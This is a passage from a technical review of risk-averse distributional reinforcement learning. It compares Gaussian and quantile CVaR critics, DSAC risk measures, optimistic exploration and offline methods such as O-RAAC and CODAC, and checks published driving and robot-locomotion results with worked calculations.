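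*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) still uses this Gaussian version as a baseline. Its factor is written as φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α, which has the same value because the bell curve is symmetric. At α = 0.1, the baseline kept the tail of its costs within the limit in all three training runs on HalfCheetah and Ant, two of the four simulated walking and running tasks.

### Crashes do not follow a bell curve

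Even the correct formula is exact only if returns are normally distributed, and a task with collisions tends to produce two separate groups of returns, one for safe drives and one for crashes. Suppose a safe drive returns 0 and one drive in a hundred crashes and returns −100. The mean is then −1 and the standard deviation is 9.95.

| α | Exact CVaR | CVaR from the Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
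| 0.1 | −10 | −18.5 |
| 0.02 | −50 | −25.1 |
| 0.01 | −100 | −27.5 |

At α = 0.1, the formula overstates the risk, because the bell curve spreads the crash's contribution to the variance over many moderately bad outcomes that never happen. At α = 0.02, it gives only half the true loss. Lowering α to guard against crashes therefore moves the critic into the range where it understates them. These figures assume the critic has learned the right variance. With the standard deviation of 1 that the sampled loss favours in this case, the Gaussian CVaR at α = 0.02 would be only −3.4.

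*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect in a toy game about spies. On each mission, a spy gathers information, which is the reward, and leaves traces, which are the cost. Bolder missions bring more of both on average. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is close to normally distributed. In the other, a spy retires after five missions if the average reward has not exceeded 0.15. Some careers are therefore much shorter than others, which gives the distribution of total cost two peaks.

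With the single-peaked cost, the Gaussian critic stayed within the limit at every α, although it was more cautious than necessary at low α. With the two-peaked cost, it stayed within the limit for α between 0.7 and 1 but exceeded it increasingly as the researchers lowered α further to demand more caution. An implicit quantile critic in the same algorithm stayed within the limit throughout.

Other researchers have made the same objection. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* argues that the Gaussian restriction may undermine the advantages of learning a distribution. *BCPPO* (2026) lists among its own limitations that a Gaussian approximation can miss multiple peaks or heavy tails. *RACER* (2024), a later method for fast driving, divides the range of returns into bins and learns a probability for each. This gives up the simple formula for CVaR, but the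 paper includes a procedure for passing gradients to the actor. Armengol Urpí and colleagues built a car test with a rare penalty, and the method of Tang and colleagues fails it.

### Left turns and merges in heavier traffic

Tang and colleagues tested the trained cars in faster and denser traffic than in training, with 100 trials for each agent in each condition. One baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used risk-neutral algorithm that improves its policy in small steps.

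In the left turn, caution did not reduce success. At every tested α up to 0.3, the cautious cars had no collisions and completed every turn, while PPO collided in 15 to 49 per cent of trials, depending on the traffic. A hundred trials without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent, but this is far below PPO's lowest rate.

The merge went differently.

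| Agent | Successful merges | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case policy gradients, α = 0.02 | 1–7% | 0–1% |
| DDPG | 95–99% | 1–5% |

The most cautious car avoided collisions because it rarely merged. At α = 0.6, the success rate recovered to between 70 and 94 per cent, still below DDPG's.

Tang and colleagues conclude that their risk-averse policies have a high success rate and generalise significantly better than other reinforcement-learning approaches. For the left turn, the comparison with PPO supports both claims. For the merge, the claim of a high success rate fails at α = 0.02 and holds only in a weaker sense at α = 0.6, because a risk-neutral agent with the same kind of actor completed more merges. The most cautious car reduced its collision rate by a few percentage points, but its success rate fell by more than 85 points.

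Even the cautious car's low collision rate is a poor measure of how safely it merges, because it counts collisions per trial, not per attempted merge. If one of the conditions had seven successful merges and one collision, one in eight of the attempts that ended in a merge or a collision would have been a crash. DDPG's worst possible combination in these ranges, 95 successes and 5 collisions, is one in twenty. The counts are too small to show that the cautious car merges less skilfully, but they give no evidence that it merges more safely.

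The merge results are also relevant to the doubt about the formula. As α rises from 0.02 to 0.6, the correct factor falls from 2.42 to 0.64, while the printed one falls only from 0.79 to 0.46. The larger drop would more easily explain such a large change in behaviour, but the smaller one might also be enough, since a small change in the penalty can switch a car from waiting to merging.

Tang and colleagues also transferred their policies to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A new simulator can also change how the car responds to the controls, which heavier traffic does not. As with the robot on a slippery floor, the learned return distribution does not account for such changes, though a cautious policy may still benefit if it keeps larger margins.

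### Refusal as a form of caution

A car that never merges has nearly the same return every time, so a risk-averse actor can prefer not to merge even when merging is usually safe. Suppose a successful merge has a return 1 higher than waiting, and a merge has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a crash, which has a return 5 lower than a success. Merging then has a mean advantage of 0.9 over waiting, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

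A risk-neutral car merges. At α = 0.6, the risk penalty lowers the advantage of merging by 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.45, and the car still merges. At α = 0.02, the penalty is 1.69, so the car waits. The exact CVaR would also favor waiting at α = 0.02, because the exact CVaR of merging equals the value of a guaranteed crash.

This is extreme conservatism. In the left turn, caution did not lower the success rate, perhaps because the car could wait for a larger gap and still finish. If no gap in the merge was safe enough at α = 0.02, the car could lower its risk further only by not merging.

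The WCSAC navigation tests show a milder form of this. Yang and colleagues had a simulated robot drive to a goal near a hazardous area, with a limit of 15 on the cost of entering it. The robot could reduce its risk by taking a longer route.

| Agent | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
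| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Limit on the mean cost only | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |

The return fell as α fell, but all the agents learned to reach the goal. The most cautious agent kept well away from the hazard, and it was the only one whose average cost over the worst tenth of runs stayed within the limit. The figures come from 300 test runs with policies from only three training runs, so the differences in return are uncertain. At α = 0.9, for example, the agent had a higher return and a lower cost than the agent that limited only the mean cost.

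Engineers could instead try to make a car drive more cautiously by raising the collision penalty, without using a risk measure. Tang and colleagues report that a penalty of 1,000 also stopped the car from trying to merge, although they give no figures. This is probably because an untrained car crashes often. If half of its early attempts end in a collision, the average penalty is 500 per attempt, and the car can learn to avoid merging before it has learned to merge well.

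## Distributional soft actor-critic: five risk measures compared

The critic for the car that did not merge could represent only normal distributions. The distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), which Ma and colleagues published in 2020 and substantially revised for a journal in 2025, uses quantiles instead. Because its critic learns the whole quantile function, the same algorithm can maximise CVaR, Wang's average or many other risk measures. Ma and colleagues compared several of these on the same tasks.

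### Soft actor-critic

DSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a probability distribution over torques and draws each action from it. The entropy of this distribution, which is the average of −log π(a|s), measures how random the policy is in state s. SAC adds a bonus for entropy to every reward and maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ,aₜ) − T log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

where T is the entropy temperature. (Ma and colleagues call it α.) The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions, so it is less likely to settle early on a poor gait.

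If the policy can be any distribution over actions, the best one chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T). Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values of 10 and 9.6. The policy takes the better action 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.2, the value used for most of the walking and running tasks, and practically always at T = 0.01.

### The distributional soft Bellman equation

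DSAC applies the same bonus to the return distribution:

Z(s,a) =ᴰ R(s,a) + γ (Z(S′,A′) − T log π(A′|S′))

For a fixed policy, this update is still a contraction, because the bonus shifts both guesses equally, just as a reward does.

The bonus also helps when the policy changes. In the two-state example of Bellemare and colleagues, a small error in one action's mean reversed the agent's choice, and a single update raised the error from 0.02 to 1. A soft policy only adjusts its probabilities. The formula that Ma and colleagues derive for this example gives an error after the update of 0.015 at T = 1 and 0.035 at T = 0.2, but 0.47 at T = 0.01. The update is therefore not a contraction in general. However, the entropy bonus leaves only one optimal policy, so the distributions cannot alternate forever between those of two equally good policies. Ma and colleagues prove that the distributions converge,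 assuming exact updates and a policy based on the mean. The proof does not cover an agent that maximises a risk measure.

### Quantiles and twin critics

As in IQN, the critic encodes each quantile fraction τ with cosines and is trained with the quantile Huber loss. Unlike IQN, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of random width, evaluates the quantile function at each interval's midpoint, and weights the result by the interval's width. In tests on six tasks, random intervals did better than equal ones, and they needed fewer parameters than learning the intervals with an extra network.

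Like SAC, DSAC trains two critics to counter overestimation. Training pushes the actor toward actions with high estimated returns, and some of these estimates are high only by mistake. SAC starts its critics from different weights and uses the lower of their two means, while DSAC takes the lower value separately at each quantile.

Suppose one critic predicts returns of 0, 50 and 100 at three equally weighted quantiles, and the other predicts 40, 50 and 60. Both means are 50, so SAC would use 50. Ma and colleagues instead take the minimum at each quantile, which gives 0, 50 and 60, with a mean of 36.7. They note that their estimate can never exceed SAC's and conclude that it is more accurate, but this follows only if SAC's estimate is too high.

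### Putting a risk measure in the actor

A risk-neutral DSAC actor maximises the mean of Z(s,a) minus T log π(a|s). The risk-sensitive actor replaces the mean with a risk measure ρ:

ρ[Z(s,a)] − T log π(a|s)

For CVaR and the Wang measure, the program can evaluate the critic at distorted fractions, as IQN does. Prospect theory's distortion function g has no simple inverse, so the program keeps the original fractions and weights each quantile by the slope g′(τ).

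An agent trained this way has one fixed risk setting. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) extends DSAC so that one agent learns a range of risk settings, and an operator can switch between them without retraining.

### Entropy inside the risk measure

In the 2020 version, Z includes the entropy bonus as well as the reward, so ρ measures the risk of their sum. This can hide risks that come from the agent's own random actions. If the two actions above have deterministic returns of 10 and 9.6, an agent with T = 0.2 takes the worse one 12 per cent of the time. The bonus, −T log π, is 0.025 for the better action and 0.425 for the worse one, so both sums are 10.025. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the sum is therefore 10.025, although that of the reward alone is 9.6.

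The cancellation is exact for a policy proportional to exp(Q/T), because −T log π then equals a constant minus Q. An actor with a bell-shaped policy can only approximate this, so the bonus may hide some of the risk and add some spread.

The 2025 version fixes the problem by giving the critic separate outputs for reward and entropy, so the actor can apply ρ to the reward distribution and take the ordinary mean of the entropy.

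### Pessimism that α does not control

Taking the minimum of the twin critics makes the agent pessimistic even at α = 1. If the two critics make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 at some quantile, the minimum is on average 5.6 too low. Estimates of low quantiles depend on few observed outcomes, so their errors are probably larger and taking the minimum lowers these estimates more. The targets use the same minimum, so the bias can accumulate from one step to the next.

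The pessimism from twin critics addresses a different kind of uncertainty than CVaR does. The critics' estimates tend to differ for actions the agent has seldom tried, whether or not the results of those actions are random. An agent with twin critics and α = 0.25 therefore avoids both variable returns and unfamiliar actions, and raising α to 1 removes only its aversion to variable returns.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, measured the bias in critics' estimates by comparing them with the returns that followed. A distributional agent with one critic overestimated on 10 of 12 tasks, while an improved agent with two critics underestimated on 9 of the 12. On the Humanoid task, the bias changed from +207 to −42. The improved agent uses whichever of its two critics' distributions has the lower mean. DSAC takes the minimum at each quantile,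 which would give a mean at least as low for the same two critics.

### Five measures on Walker2d

The 2020 version compared a neutral agent with five risk-sensitive ones on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with five training runs per agent. The measures give very different values for the long stride from the first example, whose ten returns have a mean of 80. The shuffle always returns 50.

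| Measure | Value of the long stride | Preferred gait |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | stride |
| Mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 75.4 | stride |
| Value at risk, α = 0.25 | 60 | stride |
| Prospect-theory weighting (CPW), 0.71 | 79.3 | stride |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | 45.2 | shuffle |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 12 | shuffle |

Of the five risk measures, CVaR produced by far the most cautious agent in this example. On Walker2d, the CVaR agent fell least often and had the lowest average return, as one would expect from a careful gait.

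It is less clear which risk the agent was avoiding. The 2025 version drops the Walker2d test. It also notes that the standard tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Walker2d, are deterministic, so the spread of returns in training must come largely from the robot's varying starting positions and its own random torques. The entropy bonus may have hidden part of the spread from the torques, and the critic's errors can add to the overall spread. Neither version tests the agents under perturbed dynamics, so the lower number of falls does not show that the CVaR agent would cope with a heavier body or a slippery floor.

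The 2020 version also tested risk-seeking on BipedalWalkerHardcore, an obstacle course for a two-legged robot, but used only the best three of six training runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the average of the best three is expected to be 0.7 standard deviations above the true average. This selection favours agents whose results vary most from run to run, as a risk-seeking agent's might, so the test cannot show whether risk-seeking helps in a typical run. The 2025 version drops this test too. Its risk-neutral agent averages 318 on the same course over all six runs, with a standard deviation of 3, while SAC scores −36.

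### One curve with opposite effects

Cumulative probability weighting (CPW) is the curve from prospect theory:

CPW(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η), with η = 0.71

Both Ma and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues use this formula with the same parameter, but they apply it in opposite ways.

In DSAC, the curve is the weighting function g, which gives the worst tenth of outcomes 16.6 per cent of the weight and the best tenth about 21 per cent. On the long stride, the extra weight on the worst outcomes nearly cancels the extra weight on the best, so the value of 79.3 is close to the mean.

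IQN uses the curve as its sampling map β, which moves τ = 0.1 up to 0.166 and τ = 0.9 down to 0.79. Fewer samples therefore come from the extremes, and the best tenth of outcomes receives only about 3 per cent of the weight.

The two versions of CPW can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an action returns −100 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise, for a mean of 8, while the alternative always returns 5. An agent using DSAC's version values the gamble at 0.1 and declines it. An agent using IQN's version values it at 14.5, more than a risk-neutral agent would, and accepts it. The Atari result, where CPW scored almost the same as the neutral setting, is therefore not evidence about CPW in DSAC.

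### Navigation with random penalties

The 2025 version tests risk measures on two tasks with random penalties. In Risky Mass Point, a point moves towards a goal and may cross a circular danger zone. At each step, the chance of a penalty of 10 is 10 per cent at the zone's centre, 3.7 per cent halfway out and 0.2 per cent at the edge. Risky Ant replaces the point with a four-legged robot, which must also learn to walk, and raises the penalty to 200. The measures include CVaR at two levels and the mean minus the semideviation, which is the root mean square shortfall below the mean. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

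| Measure used in training | Mass Point, mean return | Mass Point, worst tenth | Ant, mean return | Ant, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |
| CPW, 0.71 | −7.16 | −12.89 | −423 | −779 |
| Mean minus semideviation | −7.20 | −11.01 | −397 | −718 |

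On Risky Mass Point, risk-averse training improved the worst tenth of returns and barely lowered the mean. On Risky Ant, the agent trained to maximise the mean of the worst tenth of returns scored lowest on that measure, about twice as bad as the risk-neutral agent. Its mean return also varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 375.

Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor exploration, since CVaR at α = 0.1 ignores the better outcomes. Suppose that early in training almost every attempt returns −900, but one movement returns −300 one time in ten. The movement's mean return is −840, which gives the actor a reason to repeat it. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is still −900, so the actor gets no signal that it is promising. With Wang's average, the best tenth of outcomes gets about 2 per cent of the weight and the movement's value is −887, a weak signal that may be enough.

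Wang's average did best on every measure on Risky Ant, and Ma and colleagues recommend it together with the semideviation. Its mean return exceeded that of the agent trained to maximise the mean, so the neutral agent had not fully learned its own task either. However, the researchers state that they limited rewards to between −10 and 10 in all experiments. If that included Risky Ant, a penalty of 200 counted as no more than 10 during training, and the agents trained with a much smaller penalty than they faced in the test.

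### Optimistic exploration

If caution prevents an agent from discovering good behaviour, one remedy is to explore boldly but evaluate the experience cautiously. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ORAC, which extends WCSAC, a method that limits the CVaR of a safety cost.

ORAC raises its reward estimate when the critics disagree, whereas the twin minimum lowers it. If two reward critics estimate 8 and 12, the twin minimum is 8. ORAC takes their mean, 10, and adds a multiple of their standard deviation, 2. With the multiplier of 3 used in one experiment, the estimate is 16. For the cost, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from each quantile and then computes CVaR. It shifts the exploring agent's average action in the direction that improves these optimistic estimates,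 and reduces the shift to zero over training. The exploring agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions more readily but still avoids actions with a bad tail of known costs.

The clearest test is a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost rises to 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The cost limit is 5, and a guard is present in 15 per cent of episodes. The short route's mean cost of 4.7 is within the limit, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route.

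| Agent | Runs that learned the long route, guard in 15% of episodes | Guard in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0% | 0% |
| WCSAC | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC | 100% | 80% |

The risk-neutral agent always learned the short route, while WCSAC in its failed runs could get stuck and take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and so did not explore it enough. The percentages are based on only ten runs. The researchers had also already added a small reward on the way to the long route because agents in early experiments explored it too little.

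ORAC's gains were smaller in a simulation of a building that must stay comfortable through power cuts. The risk-neutral agent had a reward of −606, WCSAC −1,418 and ORAC −1,299, so ORAC recovered about 15 per cent of the difference between WCSAC and the risk-neutral agent. It also kept the tail cost within the limit, while even the average cost of the risk-neutral agent exceeded it. Much of the remaining difference may be reward that an agent must give up to store energy for power cuts, which more exploration would not recover. ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, so its bold exploration is easier to justify in a simulator than on a real robot.

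### The critic's slope

Better exploration provides more data, but improving the actor also requires an accurate slope from the critic. A critic can predict returns well and still have a slope with the wrong sign. Suppose its error is 0.1 sin(50a), where a is the torque. The predicted return is off by at most 0.1, but its slope with respect to a can be off by 5. If the true slope is 2, the critic's slope may be −3, and the actor will reduce the torque when it should increase it.

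Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, give a bound for this effect. They treat the slope of the return as a random quantity with its own distribution, and prove that the error in the actor's gradient is at most

L/(1 − γ) × the average Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated slope distributions

where L limits how strongly the policy's output responds to its weights. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the bound permits small errors in the slope to cause large errors in the update.

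The agent learns a model of the next state and reward, differentiates through it, and trains the critic to match the distribution of gradients as well as returns. Without noise, it matched the other methods on six MuJoCo tasks. It outperformed them on three of the six when the researchers rescaled the observations at random in each episode, and on three when they added random noise to positions and velocities.

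The actor in this work maximises the mean, and the bound applies to that case. The problem is harder for a CVaR actor because it relies on the slopes of the lowest quantiles, which are sparsely observed. DSAC trains its critic only on returns, so its loss does not directly penalise errors in those slopes.

### Another algorithm called DSAC

Duan and colleagues use the name DSAC for a different algorithm, and call its improved version DSAC-T. Their DSAC also adds a distributional critic to SAC, but the critic is Gaussian. It learns the distribution to reduce overestimation, and the actor maximises the mean plus the entropy bonus, so the agent is risk-neutral. *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes a related version that has an adversary and does penalise variance.

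Two different algorithms are called DSAC, so their published scores are easy to confuse. On BipedalWalkerHardcore, Duan and colleagues report 77 for DSAC-T and −31 for their original DSAC, while Ma and colleagues report 318 for their DSAC. On Humanoid, DSAC-T scored 10,829 and the DSAC of Ma and colleagues scored 8,673. The two groups used different training settings and averaged scores differently, so the algorithms can't be ranked from these results. All the scores are for risk-neutral agents.

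## Offline risk-averse actor-critic: a rare penalty and a Gaussian tail

The most cautious DSAC agents did badly on Risky Ant, apparently because they explored too little. But outside a simulator, a robot that explores new movements will sometimes break. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns without exploring, from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states that another controller produced. Armengol Urpí and colleagues combined this setting with a risk-averse actor in the offline risk-averse actor-critic (O-RAAC). They first tested the actor and critic on a simple car that was free to explore, and then tested the full algorithm on recorded data from simulated robots.

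### Staying close to the recorded actions

O-RAAC uses the quantile critic and the actor update described earlier, with eight quantile fractions per update. The actor adds no noise of its own, because noise would widen the spread of returns and bring little benefit to an agent that does not explore.

Learning from a fixed dataset can cause bootstrapping error. The critic's target includes the estimated return of the next action, which the actor chooses. If that action isn't in the dataset, the critic has to extrapolate. If its estimate is too high, the actor moves towards the action, no new experience corrects the mistake, and the error spreads to earlier steps through the Bellman equation.

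To limit it, O-RAAC builds each action from two parts:

a = b + λ ξ(s,b)

The first part, b, imitates the recorded actions. The second is a correction from a network ξ, which is trained to raise the CVaR and outputs values between −1 and 1. Multiplying the output by λ (unrelated to the λ in Wang's measure) limits the size of the correction. With b = 0.4 and λ = 0.25, the final torque lies between 0.15 and 0.65. At λ = 0 the agent only imitates, and as λ approaches 1 the bootstrapping error returns. Most of the robot experiments used λ = 0.25.

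A variational autoencoder supplies b. Its encoder turns a recorded state and action into a short noisy code, and its decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training penalises the squared reconstruction error and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. To act, the program draws a code from that distribution and decodes it. If the recorded controller sometimes took a long step and sometimes a short one from the same state, different codes can reproduce both, whereas a network trained to predict a single action might output a useless average. The correction is deterministic, so all the randomness in the policy comes from the imitation.

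### A car with a speed limit

In the car test, a car starts from rest and drives along a line to a goal 2.5 units away. The agent sets the acceleration, between −1 and 1, every 0.1 units of time. It receives a reward of −10 at each step and 370 for reaching the goal. At each step where its speed is above 1, the car has a 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 25, which stands for a crash or a fine.

Here, Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained three agents: their quantile agent and the Gaussian agent from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, both with α = 0.1, and D4PG, a risk-neutral actor-critic with a quantile critic. The agents learned by trial and error, with no recorded data to imitate. The results are averages over five training runs.

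| Agent | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| Gaussian | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 | 24 |
| Risk-neutral | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |

The quantile agent never exceeded the limit, so it faced no random penalties and its CVaR equals its mean. The other two accelerated at full power throughout. This was the right choice for the risk-neutral agent, but the Gaussian agent was supposed to maximise CVaR and achieved a third of the quantile agent's.

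A car can achieve a higher CVaR than the quantile agent's drive, which the paper describes as the best by that measure. It can accelerate at full power for ten steps, reaching a speed of exactly 1, and then hold that speed to arrive after 30 steps with a guaranteed return of 70.

### Was the Gaussian shape to blame?

Armengol Urpí and colleagues blame the Gaussian assumption. The total penalty follows a binomial distribution, and they argue that thirteen risky steps are too few for it to resemble a Gaussian. They add that the Gaussian agent underestimated the variance of the fast drive and therefore overestimated its CVaR.

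The published figures are enough to check the first part. Thirteen independent chances of a penalty give the return a standard deviation of 25 × √(13 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 36. A Gaussian with this spread and a mean of 79.8 has a CVaR of

79.8 − 1.755 × 36 = 16.5

This is close to the measured 15.8 and well below 48. A Gaussian critic with the right mean and variance would have preferred the slow drive, so the Gaussian shape alone does not explain the speeding. The penalty is rare at any one step, but more than nine in ten fast drives incur it at least once. The distribution of the total penalty over a fast drive is therefore much closer to a bell curve than the distribution of returns for a car that crashes once in a hundred drives.

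Twelve chances of a penalty fit the published mean slightly better than thirteen, since 370 − 230 − 12 × 5 = 80. The thirteenth risky step is probably the arrival at the goal. With twelve chances, the exact CVaR is 15.9 and the Gaussian formula gives 19, an error of about three points. The error would have to exceed 32 points to make speeding look better than the quantile agent's drive.

One possible cause is the incorrect factor printed in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. At α = 0.1, the printed factor is 0.74 instead of 1.755, which gives speeding a CVaR of about 53. This is higher than the quantile agent's drive, at 48, but lower than the best drive within the limit, at 70.

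The other possible explanation is that the critic underestimates the variance. Speeding looks better than a certain 48 if the critic estimates a standard deviation below 18, which is half the true value. The variance recursion in the 2019 paper could produce such an error because it treats the reward as fixed by the state and action and attributes all uncertainty to the next state. In the car test, the next state is certain and only the reward is random. Applying the recursion with the average reward would therefore give a variance of zero. With sampled rewards, the targets would average to the correct variance, but the loss could still distort the estimate because it compares standard deviations.

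These calculations ignore discounting, which reduces the value of a goal reward that arrives late. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct formula gives speeding a CVaR of about −12, compared with −4 for the quantile agent's drive and 16 for the best drive within the limit. The printed formula gives speeding 18, more than either. So the correct formula favours slowing down with or without discounting, while the printed one can favour speeding. The paper does not report the variances that the Gaussian critic learned, which would help decide between the two explanations.

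### Random penalties for deterministic robots

For the offline experiments, Armengol Urpí and colleagues used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots in MuJoCo. They chose the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and Half-Cheetah, which also runs on two legs but cannot end an episode by falling. These simulations are deterministic, so a policy trained to maximize a tail average would have almost no risk to avoid. The researchers therefore had to add random penalties to the rewards.

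| Robot | Behaviour that risks a penalty | Penalty | Chance per step | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | speed above 4 (above 10 for expert data) | 70 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Hopper | torso tilt beyond 0.1 radians | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Walker | torso tilt beyond 0.5 radians | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |

Hopper and Walker episodes end when the robot falls, which happens at twice the tilt threshold. An earlier workshop version by Armengol Urpí and colleagues lists the chance of a penalty for Half-Cheetah as 0.05 but reports the same results, so one of the two figures is presumably a misprint.

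The penalties change the score without affecting how the agent moves. For example, a Half-Cheetah keeps running after it incurs a penalty that is meant to represent a breakdown. The agents therefore learn to avoid behaviour that the researchers marked as risky in advance, and the test provides little evidence of how they would handle slipping or being pushed.

### Higher tails and longer episodes

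The medium recordings come from a partly trained agent. In the table below, the risk-neutral version is O-RAAC with the mean in place of CVaR. BEAR, another risk-neutral offline algorithm, penalises the whole policy for departing from the recorded one.

| Robot, medium data | Agent | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Mean return | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | O-RAAC, α = 0.1 | 214 | 331 | 200 |
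| | Risk-neutral version | 66 | 341 | 200 |
| | BEAR | 15 | 312 | 200 |
| Hopper | O-RAAC, α = 0.1 | 1,416 | 1,482 | 499 |
| | Risk-neutral version | 1,008 | 1,098 | 359 |
| | BEAR | 1,252 | 1,575 | 481 |
| Walker | O-RAAC, α = 0.1 | 751 | 1,282 | 397 |
| | Risk-neutral version | 31 | 308 | 249 |
| | BEAR | 517 | 1,318 | 468 |

On Half-Cheetah, O-RAAC had three times the CVaR of its risk-neutral version at nearly the same mean. On Hopper and Walker, both its CVaR and its mean were higher. These two robots collect reward at every step until they fall, so an early fall forfeits the rest of the episode's reward and puts that episode in the lower tail. Preventing falls therefore usually raises both the mean and the CVaR. On Hopper, staying upright longer accounts for the entire difference in means, since both versions earned about 3 points per step. On Walker, O-RAAC also earned more per step,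 3.2 points compared with 1.2.

BEAR, however, had a higher mean than O-RAAC on both robots. The paper states that O-RAAC's episodes last longer than its competitors' wherever a fall ends the episode, but BEAR's lasted longer on Walker.

Imitation was essential. Without it, the CVaR on the medium data fell to −55 for Half-Cheetah, 71 for Hopper and 55 for Walker. On the expert Hopper data, the agent without imitation stayed upright for all 500 steps but earned only 0.95 points per step. Hopper gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so the robot was probably standing almost still.

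The reported figures come from the version of each policy that reached the best CVaR in periodic trials during training. Someone with only recorded data could not run such trials. Choosing by CVaR may also have lowered the mean return reported for the risk-neutral agents.

### Caution or better learning

In the car test, a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one should behave differently. Speeding saves seven steps over the best drive within the limit, which adds 70 to the return, but penalties subtract 60 on average. Speeding therefore raises the mean return slightly and lowers the CVaR a great deal.

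The Half-Cheetah penalty does not separate the two goals in this way. The reward is about one point per step for each unit of speed, so breaking the limit of 4 makes up for an average penalty of 7 only at speeds above 11. A risk-neutral agent that learned perfectly would therefore stay below the limit too, and the difference in CVaR between O-RAAC and its risk-neutral version may come partly from how well each agent learned the task. O-RAAC trained with α = 0.25 also reached a CVaR of 252 at α = 0.1, while the agent trained for that level reached 214. A version with prospect-theory weighting, which is usually close to risk-neutral, reached 253.

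*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats the test with the same penalties and a new method, CODAC. CODAC discourages actions that are rare in the dataset by lowering the critic's quantiles for them, rather than by training the actor to imitate the data.

| Agent, medium data | Half-Cheetah CVaR | Hopper CVaR | Walker CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAAC, original paper | 214 | 1,416 | 751 |
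| O-RAAC, repeated | 91 | 768 | 663 |
| CODAC, risk-neutral | −42 | 953 | 1,159 |
| CODAC, α = 0.1 | −28 | 976 | 902 |

O-RAAC did worse in the repeat on all three robots, especially Hopper. Each trained agent was tested on only ten episodes, so the worst tenth is a single episode and the figures are noisy. Even so, risk-neutral CODAC had a better tail than O-RAAC on Hopper and Walker, and training CODAC for CVaR made it worse on Walker. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the mean and the CVaR are highly correlated on these datasets, and that CVaR estimates may vary too much for stable training.

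### When the record is a poor example

An agent that imitates the recorded controller also copies its flaws. In another test from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, the data came from a risk-neutral agent that steered a point to a goal, often through a danger zone. Over 100 test episodes, O-RAAC spent 139 steps in the zone, more than the 94 of the agent it had learned from. CODAC with α = 0.1 spent none, although the data contained no example of such careful behaviour.

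Imitation also failed to contain the bootstrapping error when the dataset mixed good and bad behaviour. On such data from Walker, without the added penalties, O-RAAC's critic predicted an average return of 770,000, but the measured return was 118. Averaging the lowest quantiles offers little protection against an error this large.

Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, point to a geometric cause. Suppose that the recorded drivers pass an obstacle by steering either 0.2 to the left or 0.2 to the right, and never go straight. If the policy imitates either choice and then adds a correction of up to 0.25, it can end up driving straight at the obstacle. The record contains no such action, so the critic has no data on it. Fukazawa and colleagues prove that as long as the policy keeps some probability on such actions, training the correction further cannot remove them.

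The new agent applies the imitation loss to the final action and trains on that loss and CVaR together. An action counted as unfamiliar if it was more than three times the typical distance from the nearest recorded action in a similar state. On data that combined medium and expert recordings, between 6 and 29 per cent of O-RAAC's actions were unfamiliar, depending on the robot, compared with about 1 per cent of the new agent's. With the same kind of penalties on Hopper, the new agent had a CVaR of 801 and O-RAAC had 375.

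### Random forces in place of penalties

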